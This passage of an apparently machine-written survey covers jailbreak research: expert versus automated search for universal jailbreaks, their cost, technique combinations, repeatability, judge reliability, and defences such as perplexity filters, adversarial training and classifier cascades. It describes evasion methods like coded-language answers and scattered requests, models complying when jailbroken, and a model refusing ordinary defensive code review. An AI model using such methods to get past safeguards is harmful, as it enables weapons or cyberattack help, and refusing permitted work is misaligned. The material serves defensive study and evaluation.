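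lift = success rate with the component − success rate without it

If combinations with a component work 12% of the time and those without it work 7% of the time, its lift is 5 percentage points. The five components that the expert favoured most relative to random search all had positive lift. Five that the expert left out had almost no lift or lowered the success rate. Much of the expert's skill was therefore knowing which components to use and which to avoid.

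That kind of knowledge is easy to write down. The lifts came from the random search, so a program could have calculated them from its first 1,000 results and used them to choose the next 500. Timm and colleagues didn't include such a program, so their result shows only that an expert beats a procedure that doesn't learn from its results, which is a much weaker baseline than the best procedure available.

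*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested whether a program could choose among known jailbreaks without relying on human intuition. It used bandit algorithms, which try several options and use feedback to gradually favour those that work best. To make the task hard, the researchers removed the 60 most successful jailbreaks and left only the ten worst. Averaged over 15 target models, the bandits still succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing among the ten evenly.

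Timm and colleagues found that the expert and the random search tended to do well on the same combinations of model and area. Across ten combinations, their average success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert had improved attacks on the same weak points rather than finding different ones. But the expert could use only the 67 components in the pool, and so had little opportunity to find a different kind of weakness.

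The rules also kept the expert from using other skills. The expert chose all 500 combinations in advance, with no particular model in mind, and couldn't change course after a refusal. The red teamers who describe sensing when to push or back off couldn't have done either under these rules. With only one expert, we also can't tell how much of the result reflects red teamers in general.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't rule out successful combinations. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean as many as 300,000 successes among 100 million combinations. AI Frontiers has mentioned a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the zeros reflect the limits of these two searches. The leaderboard excluded programs that adapt to a live target, mainly because of their cost, but such programs have succeeded against strong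 classifiers.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so counting them may not be the right way to compare an expert with a program. The random search averaged about $58 per jailbreak found for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for the strongest two models at more than $14,000, if the pool contains a universal jailbreak at all. These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took considerable expertise to build.

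Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The correction raises the estimate when the successful prompts are variations on one idea, because an attacker is less likely to find a single cluster than any one of several. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, a candidate needs 20 attempts on average, and 1 candidate in 50 is universal. Finding a universal one then costs 0.02 × 20 × 50 = $20, or $40 if the correction for near-duplicates doubles the estimate.

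The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the procedure allocates its budget. Testing every candidate thoroughly would cost $719 to $954 for Grok in the four areas where random search succeeded. Giving each candidate an eight-request trial first, and dropping the obvious failures, would cost $102 to $206. A person saves money in the same way by abandoning a bad idea after a few refusals, and a procedure can do this with one line of code. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either model.

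### Do more tricks make a better jailbreak?

*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether jailbreaks work better when techniques are combined, as the expert's success might suggest. It used 12 simple techniques, including translation, role-play and odd spelling. A language model rewrote each request with one technique, then rewrote the result with another. The researchers tried all 132 ordered pairs on 520 harmful requests and three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

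A pair counted as successful only if both techniques were still recognisable in the final prompt and the pair worked better than either technique alone. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs qualified, depending on the model, and no pair gave a consistent improvement on all three models.

The second rewrite often erased the first. Odd spelling rarely survived when it was applied first, presumably because a model that turns a garbled request into a story writes the story in normal English. Techniques that changed the argument instead of the letters survived more often. Timm and colleagues had a similar problem and allowed only one transformation per prompt, because chaining them tends to produce text that the target can't read.

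Other pairs only seemed to help. A fictional setting was by far the strongest technique, working alone on 47% to 70% of the requests, while all 12 techniques averaged 7% to 15%. Adding fiction to a weak technique usually raised its success rate, but the pair did worse than fiction alone. A jailbreaker who started with the weak technique would see a big improvement and might keep both, even though dropping the weak one would work better.

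These results don't contradict the early finding by Wei and colleagues that the best combinations beat single methods. Some combinations work well, but most don't, and the good ones change from model to model. Bugnot and colleagues used no feedback and stopped at two techniques, so a smarter search would probably find more good combinations. They also measured the pairs only on prompts where both techniques had survived, but the single techniques on all 520, which could favour some pairs for reasons unrelated to the combination.

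Knowing what goes with what is therefore a real skill that lets an expert skip many useless prompts, but that knowledge can be written down in a table with 132 entries.

### What expertise still adds

A written procedure can serve an attacker about as well as a skilled person when the model is poorly defended. Blind random search finds a universal jailbreak for such a model for less than $300, and an attacker who has one has little need for the hundreds an expert could have found. We don't yet know whether a procedure can match an expert against a well-defended model. Experts have broken such systems with hours of work, and adaptive programs have broken some of them too, but nobody seems to have compared the two on the same jailbreaking task with the same number of tries and the same feedback.

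An expert still has an advantage when attempts are limited. A company can restrict requests or ban accounts, which may stop a program that needs thousands of failed attempts. An expert who succeeds with half the combinations they try is much harder to stop this way than a random search that succeeds with one in fifty. A program that has already learned from other models would share some of this advantage, though the uneven results across models suggest that it would have to relearn part of the job for each new target.

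People also supplied much of the knowledge these programs use. Reasoning models worked from a list of persuasive strategies, and FAR.AI's random search drew on techniques that hobbyists and researchers had already invented. A program with only random letters and a dictionary would be far less effective.

*Claudini* (2026) gives the clearest measure of how much these procedures depend on earlier methods. Its researchers asked AI agents to improve the search algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 earlier methods. The agents beat every method in the library, mostly by recombining existing parts and adjusting their settings. They did much worse when they started with only one basic method, even with internet access. Genuinely new ideas were rare in both cases, though the researchers suspect this was partly because their set-up made the agents run each attack to the end before changing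 anything.

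## Do jailbreak results repeat when someone else tries them?

A result repeats when the same prompt gets a forbidden answer from the same model again, and a method repeats when another person follows the same steps and finds a new jailbreak. Either can happen without the other. Anyone could copy a DAN prompt in early 2023 without learning how to write one, while a search program may find a jailbreak every time it runs but produce prompts that rarely work twice.

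*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* retested each successful text prompt 100 times. The prompts produced harmful answers only about 30% of the time, with rates ranging from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude Sonnet.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested repeatability more directly by running one automated attack three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random starting point, and comparing which requests it succeeded on. The average correlation between runs was 0.62, where 1 would mean identical lists and 0 would mean no more overlap than chance. If each run succeeded on half of 100 requests, two runs would have the same outcome on about 81 of them. Inconsistent judging caused little of the difference between runs, since two sets of the judge's verdicts on the same answers had a correlation of 0.93.

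### Luck or insight?

Suppose a jailbreaker writes 40 versions of a prompt for the imaginary chatbot that refuses questions about watering gardens. They try each version once, and every version has the same 5% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

If a jailbreaker tries 40 prompts that each have a 5% chance of working, two will work on average. The jailbreaker can easily credit a divider or a turn of phrase in the ones that worked, although those prompts are no better than the rest.

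Fresh tries can separate luck from a real improvement. The jailbreaker should keep the winning version unchanged and decide in advance how many more times to send it, say, 20. The original success doesn't count, because it is the reason they picked that version.

| True success rate of the winning version | Average successes in 20 fresh tries | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no better than the rest) | 1 | 0.3% |
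| 20% | 4 | 37% |
| 50% | 10 | 99% |

Luck would be a very poor explanation for five or more successes. But a version that works 20% of the time, four times as often as the others, would usually succeed fewer than five times, so detecting smaller improvements takes more tries.

Even a good result here shows only that the prompt works, because a person with no insight can find a good prompt by luck. To test the person's insight, someone would have to ask them for another 40 versions and compare these with 40 random ones. The expert in the study by Timm and colleagues passed a test of this kind by choosing 500 combinations in advance that did far better than random search.

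### How many tries went into the score?

The same arithmetic affects published success rates. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 50 harmful requests that Llama 2 7B had refused when asked once. They sent each request 100 times, with the wording unchanged and an ordinary randomness setting. A judge following a detailed scoring guide found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One of the researchers also read the answers and put the figure at about 42%.

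Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. They also accept that asking more often may just produce more garbled answers that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Under either explanation, a jailbreak that gets 100 tries should have to do better than the plain request does in 100 tries.

Many studies don't compare jailbreak methods on equal terms. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B. The paper's own method collected 392 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while GCG got only one answer per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the 89%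 and 31% figures measure different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar* without any jailbreak, sampling 50 answers to each. They used a very high temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the questions. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for LAA, the best of their 17 attacks on that model. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the success credited to sophisticated attacks may come from repeated sampling.

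The choice of questions also explains part of the 83%. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model would probably answer without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions about political activities.

The number of tries can reverse the ranking of two jailbreaks. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues compared a science-fiction template with a program that keeps rewording the request. The program scored 64% and the template 32% when the program could collect up to 25 answers and the template got one. When each could collect up to five, the template scored 66% and the program 16%. The change also cut the program's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

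Another person who follows a published method may also choose different settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much this matters for an attack that teaches the model an invented code. They tried 36 combinations of two settings on Mistral 7B. The best combination succeeded on 81% of 100 requests, but the average was only 16%. They summarise the gap as:

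sensitivity = (best rate − average rate) ÷ best rate = (81 − 16) ÷ 81 ≈ 0.80

Someone who knew only the general idea of this attack would probably be disappointed. But someone who tried all 36 combinations of settings would succeed on every request at least once, because different settings worked on different requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, which was harder to jailbreak, the best combination worked on 17% of requests, and at least one of the 36 worked on 43%. A single reported success rate can therefore be higher than a method usually achieves, yet lower than an attacker could reach by trying many settings.

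### Who decides that it worked?

Some early results didn't repeat because the jailbreaks had never really worked. In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), GPT-4 mostly produced vague or incoherent text. One of the original examples had looked alarming because it stopped partway through the answer, but the full answers contained nothing anyone could act on.

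Souly and colleagues blamed judges that count any answer without a refusal as a success. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores an answer from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two scores also run from 0 to 1, so an answer that is neither specific nor convincing gets 0, just like a refusal.

Five people then rated 1,361 answers from four models, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of several automated judges. A judge that searched for common refusal phrases overrated the answers by an average of 0.48 on the same scale. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to place worse jailbreaks above better ones. StrongREJECT overrated the answers by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

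Later judges still disagree widely. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, applied seven existing automated judges and a new one of their own to five attacks on four models, with 200 requests per attack. These are the results for ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, on GPT-4o mini:

| Judge | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 6.0% |
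| Liu and colleagues' judge | 20.0% |
| Five graduate students, by majority vote | 22.5% |
| PAIR's scoring prompt | 33.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 42.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | 77.0% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 83.0% |
| Search for words of refusal | 88.0% |

The students counted an answer as a failure if it was irrelevant, too vague to use or factually wrong. ReNeLLM often failed because it changed the question, for example from stealing sensitive information to ordinary theft. The answer could still sound harmful, so a judge that checks only for harmful content would pass it. Some of the spread in the table therefore comes from different definitions of success.

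The judge from Liu and colleagues uses an "anchored reference", a list of keywords and facts that a real answer to the original request must contain. It checks in turn whether the answer refuses, stays on the subject, gives enough detail and gets the facts right. Without the reference, the same judge gave ReNeLLM 25.5%.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, made a harder test by leaving out obvious refusals. They labelled 330 answers from GPT-4o mini by hand, counting 73 as successes, and tried eight existing judging methods on them. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. Only three methods beat the 78% that would come from labelling every answer a failure. One scored exactly 78% because it found none of the 73 successes. The method from *JailbreakRadar* found nearly all of them, but fewer than a quarter of the answers it labelled successes were real ones.

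The researchers' own judge, JailMeter, first removes the parts of an answer unrelated to the original question, such as role-play, and then judges the rest. It was right 97% of the time.

That ranking changed when someone else tested it. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on the same 330 answers. JailMeter ranked behind three of them, and StrongREJECT's accuracy rose from 81% to 93%. Huang and colleagues had run both judges on GPT-4o mini, while Mu used a newer Qwen model, which probably explains much of the change. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, came first. It also came first on a second set of 400 answers, though its developers had built that set.

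Judges also have different weaknesses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that wrapping an answer in extra text, without changing its content, fooled every general-purpose model used as a judge. The extra text had little effect on a classifier trained for the job, but the researchers could fool that classifier with access to its weights.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage a judge can do:

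measured rate = (share of successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it passes × (1 − true rate))

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) used a panel of models as judges. The panel missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful, and the benchmark's developers found no better combination of models. If those error rates applied everywhere, a model that gave harmful answers 2% of the time would get a measured rate of 39%, and one that gave them five times as often, 10% of the time, would get 42%.

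The developers warn against reading the rates as precise and grade each system against a fixed reference, so that shared errors partly cancel out. This works only if the judges make similar mistakes on every system, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that they may not. Researchers had already found that Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in an unusual way, and that judges often mistook these answers for harmful ones.

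*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a fast judge to steer the attack, then had five models from different companies check each apparent success. This makes it harder for an attack to be counted as a success just by exploiting quirks of the judge that guided it.

### Rebuilding published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest attempt to repeat published jailbreak research. The team had AI agents turn papers into working programs. One agent read the paper and wrote a plan, another wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the plan line by line. The agents rebuilt 30 attacks, in an average of 28 minutes each. For 22 of the attacks, the agents could also consult the original researchers' code.

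Fang and colleagues tested each rebuilt attack on the same kind of model as the original paper, with the same requests and, where possible, the same judge. The rebuilt attacks scored an average of 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but higher and lower results cancel out in that average. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was 5.7 points. One attack fell from 72% to 56%, and another rose from 68% to 88%.

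Fang and colleagues attribute part of that 20-point rise to better handling of retries, so the rebuilt version may have succeeded partly because it got more attempts. The procedure also favoured high scores, because a stronger agent looked for mistakes and revised the code when an attack scored more than 10 points below its paper's result, but not when it scored too high. Without these repairs, the rebuilt attacks would have scored slightly below the published results on average.

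Still, most of the published numbers could be roughly repeated, which is better than the history of empty jailbreaks might suggest. The written descriptions alone were often not enough. For five attacks, the agents worked both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86% with the code and 67% without it, compared with 77% in the papers. Having the code raised one attack's success rate by 49 points. The code mostly supplied small details that the papers had left out, such as default settings and the exact format of an answer. A person following only the written method might fail because those details are missing and conclude that they lack some special talent.

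A replication that uses the same judge as the original also repeats that judge's mistakes. When the agents rebuilt DeepInception, the science-fiction template, it succeeded 42.0% of the time on GPT-4, compared with 41.6% in the paper. But when Nguyen and colleagues tried DeepInception on three other models, its success rate was 66%, 37% or 0%, depending on which of three judges they used.

The choice of model matters just as much. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never worked and one succeeded 94% of the time. On the open model GPT-OSS 120B, half of the attacks never worked, including that one, but another succeeded 82% of the time. A jailbreak that works reliably on one model can therefore fail on another.

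### Results that nobody else can check

Pliny keeps a public collection of prompts that anyone can test. In July 2026, however, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak technique but withheld the details for disclosure, which normally means companies get them before the public does. This is a sensible way to treat a serious weakness, but outsiders can't repeat the result or tell how many attempts failed, who judged the answers or how many kinds of request the technique covers.

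Publishing a jailbreak can also make it harder to repeat, because companies can then patch it. After researchers released a set of GCG prompts in 2024, the prompts' success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably for this reason, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). If a published prompt is refused a month later, that doesn't show the original result was false. Checking the result would require the same version of the model, which companies often withdraw.

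An independent tester could check a secret technique without publishing it. The tester would choose new requests, the jailbreaker would apply the technique a fixed number of times to each, and a separate judge would grade the answers. The tester could then publish only the counts, which would be far more informative than screenshots because screenshots leave out failures.

How much evidence the public needs depends on the claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that one repeated success can be strong evidence that a model can give a particular harmful answer. If a false success would pass the check 5% of the time, passing multiplies the odds that the success is real by 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. But a claim that a technique is universal is about a rate, so it needs many separate requests. Kaur also counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert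 sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the last reply.

Failed searches are harder to interpret. Suppose a tester sends 520 harmful prompts and gets no harmful answers. Kaur calculates that this is good evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. A company's unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak is therefore much more reassuring about common weaknesses than about rare ones. The calculation also assumes that the attack is more likely to succeed on an unsafe model than on a safe one. If it works equally often on both, the result can't show which kind of model was tested.

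### When everyone agrees on what the model did

The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 was instead about whether the model's behavior counted as a jailbreak. Nobody seriously disputed that the model had refused to review some code for security problems and then agreed to fix it.

The US directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, even inside the United States. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for all customers. In the statement Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic complained that there were no details of the security concern in the government's letter and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

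Anthropic had seen a demonstration, though, and did not call it fake. It replied that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same objection to jailbreak studies without a proper baseline. If an ordinary request to another model gets the same help, the technique has added little to what an attacker can do. But that doesn't mean Fable 5's restriction worked, because the model helped with something close to what it had just refused.

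Katie Moussouris, the security expert who assessed the report, received it from Anthropic and said the company wasn't paying her. In the post that Willison quoted, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She thought the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that a company couldn't remove the model's ability to answer them without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs.

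Under the definition in *SoK*, the answer must fulfil the original harmful request, so the two sides disagree about whether the original request was harmful. If "review the code for security issues" is a harmful request, then "fix this code" looks like a successful, very simple jailbreak, though the researchers did part of the work by hand. If reviewing code is ordinary defence, as Moussouris argued, the model was wrong to refuse and there was nothing to jailbreak. Running the same prompts again can't settle this, because both sides expect the same output.

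The government doesn't seem to have published a test that Anthropic could pass to get the directive lifted. Axios reported that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the directive.

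## Which defences stop these prompts, and what still gets through?

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any deep-learning model, so the company aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Companies combine several defences to do this, and each works better on some techniques than on others.

### Filters for improbable text

Many dividers and adversarial suffixes look like nothing a person would write, so an obvious defence is to block improbable text. A filter can run a small language model over the prompt and record the probability, pᵢ, that it gives to each of the n tokens. The usual summary of these probabilities is called perplexity:

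perplexity = exp(−(1/n) ∑ log pᵢ)

A text's perplexity is 20 if the model assigns every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 10,000 if it assigns each one 1 in 10,000, as it might with random symbols.

This defence should work best on text that is strange throughout, such as a cipher, heavy leetspeak or a short request with a nonsense suffix. *Broken-Token* proposes a similar measure that takes less compute, the ratio of characters to tokens. A poem or a persona written in fluent English would usually pass, because its tokens are ordinary.

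A perplexity filter can also miss a short divider in a long prompt. If someone adds ten symbols, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, to 500 tokens that average 1 in 20, the perplexity rises only from 20 to about 23. The filter could score short stretches of text separately, but it would also flag passwords, computer code and tables of figures.

### Training on known jailbreaks

OpenAI uses attacker models to write jailbreaks, then trains its chatbots to refuse them. It tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a fixed set of such prompts, without the classifiers that its products use alongside the model.

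| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so Sol's low scores don't show how it does in ordinary use. Astra may have seen similar prompts in training, but half of each set came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt in the other half, it must have refused about 95% of that attacker's prompts on high-risk biology (2 × 97.3 − 100 = 94.6) and 83% on cyber. The training therefore carried over to new jailbreaks, at least when a similar program wrote them.

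A high refusal rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. In a harder test, OpenAI let attackers adapt over several turns and counted the defence as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

This kind of training should be strongest against prompts that already circulate, including the famous personas. The security company 0DIN tests new models against jailbreaks it already knows. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing. Better classifiers may also explain part of the decline.

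### One template on 23 models

A model that refuses familiar techniques one at a time may still fail when someone combines them. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, discovered this while developing monitors to catch AI agents that secretly misbehave. The monitors needed realistic examples to learn from, so in August 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote a prompt that made models produce them. In September, Barton-Cooper spent two or three hours turning that prompt into a universal jailbreak.

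Other people had already published every technique in the template, including personas and appeals to authority. Barton-Cooper, an engineer who wasn't thinking about jailbreaking, had included them to make the original prompt work. Pliny, a jailbreaker who works by feel, independently arrived at a similar jailbreak soon afterwards.

Barton-Cooper published the results in 2026 but withheld the template. The test covered 23 models from seven companies and used 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers with StrongREJECT, and only a perfect score counted as a successful jailbreak.

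The template worked 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. It worked on every request to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and on no requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. A biologist who reviewed some of the Gemini and Grok answers found gaps and scientific mistakes, but also extensive, usable detail on dangerous subjects.

Barton-Cooper estimated how much of the resistance came from separate filters by counting empty replies. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing to 64% of the jailbreak prompts, and to all of them when it reasoned first. Some of the Grok models blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests but none of the same requests inside the template, so the template got them all past the filter. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no empty replies and never complied, which suggests that its training was enough without a filter. But a company can show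 a short message when it blocks a prompt, so a lack of empty replies doesn't prove that there was no filter.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked plainly, mostly explaining that the information was public. It answered none of them when they were put in the jailbreak template. A recognisable jailbreak can evidently make a refusal more likely, as Wei and colleagues found when an early Claude refused a harmless request inside a role-play.

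Barton-Cooper also removed the template's six components one at a time, without revealing which was which. Removing the most important one cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave harmful answers to 47% of the requests. Five of the six components affected the success rate on at least one model. The sixth made no difference, although Barton-Cooper had expected it to contribute.

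The test was limited because it left out the newest models and switched reasoning off, and because removing a component also shortened the prompt. Still, the person who wrote the prompt was wrong about one of its six components, and the importance of the others varied by model.

### Reasoning about a request before answering

A reasoning model has a chance to work out what a disguised request is asking for before it writes the first word of its answer. Barton-Cooper ran most of the models both ways:

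| Model | Template succeeded, reasoning off or minimal | Template succeeded, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |

Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning. Kimi K2.5 still complied with 42 requests. In those cases it wrote about two and a half times as much reasoning, arguing, for example, that the information was already public. The Gemini 2.5 models seemed to accept the template immediately and use the extra reasoning to make their answers more detailed.

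Reasoning helps only if the model uses it to judge the request. Newer Gemini models improved with reasoning while older ones got worse, which suggests that Google changed how it trains them to reason. In principle, this defence could work against any disguise the model can decode, including verse. But attackers can also fake the model's reasoning, as Ye and colleagues showed, and in experiments by Meincke and colleagues, persuasion still worked on models that reasoned first.

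### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's classifiers from a "constitution", a list of forbidden subjects, such as buying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote examples of both. The researchers then translated, reworded and disguised the examples with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the subject whatever the style.

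The system had an input classifier and an output classifier, so even if a persona or odd suffix stopped the main model from refusing, the output classifier could still block the answer.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 of them took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

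None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. The best reports mostly exploited the automated grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to contain enough of the right terms. None of the successful attacks used Pliny's "God-Mode" template, which works on models without classifiers.

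The clearest evidence for the classifiers comes from running a sample of the same prompts through different versions of the system:

| System | Prompts that got a detailed harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The figure for the model with no safety training is probably low because the rewording often changed the question. Ordinary safety training made almost no further difference, while the classifiers stopped nearly all of these prompts.

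But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The bounty programme's thousands of hours of testing are evidence only for the prototype, because participants did not attack the later version.

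Sharma and colleagues also argued that an incomplete jailbreak is little use for a long project. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, as the best red teamer did, the chance of getting all the answers for ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't independent and an attacker may find missing answers elsewhere.

### The 2026 successor

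*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with two ways to get past the earlier system. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language. Suppose the chatbot that refuses gardening questions agrees to call water "silver" and flower beds "sleepers". It can then write "give the sleepers silver at dusk", and a classifier that sees only this sentence will find nothing about gardens.

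These tricks also made the answers worse. On a difficult science test, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find less damaging versions.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to the expensive one:

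cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In the early version, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on 10% of traffic, so the total was about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The final version replaced the first stage with a probe that reads the main model's activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the model calculates these activations anyway. It passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the total to about 0.055, or an eighth of the earlier figure.

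Red teamers attacked all four designs. A weakness counted as serious if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
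| Final version, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are large, but the evidence that the final version is safer is weaker than it looks. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the two-stage version's rate, that chance is 48%. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

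No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, a month after the paper appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that closed models had been hard to attack because outsiders can't see their internal parameters. Difficult ciphers can also evade Anthropic's classifier, though they make the model less accurate.

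### How long it takes to break a model

The AI Security Institute often measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In a talk dated 1 December 2025, Davies, who leads its red team, called this a rough measure. It depends on the attackers as well as the model. The team broke one model in 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, while a model released six months later took 7 hours and needed new work. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, gives a 40-fold increase in the time needed for biological misuse, probably for the same two models.

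The time a jailbreak takes can depend as much on the subject of the request as on the model. Davies's team needed about five hours to get past one model's defences on biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Screenshots of a jailbroken model can therefore be genuine even if the company's claims about its best-protected subjects are true.

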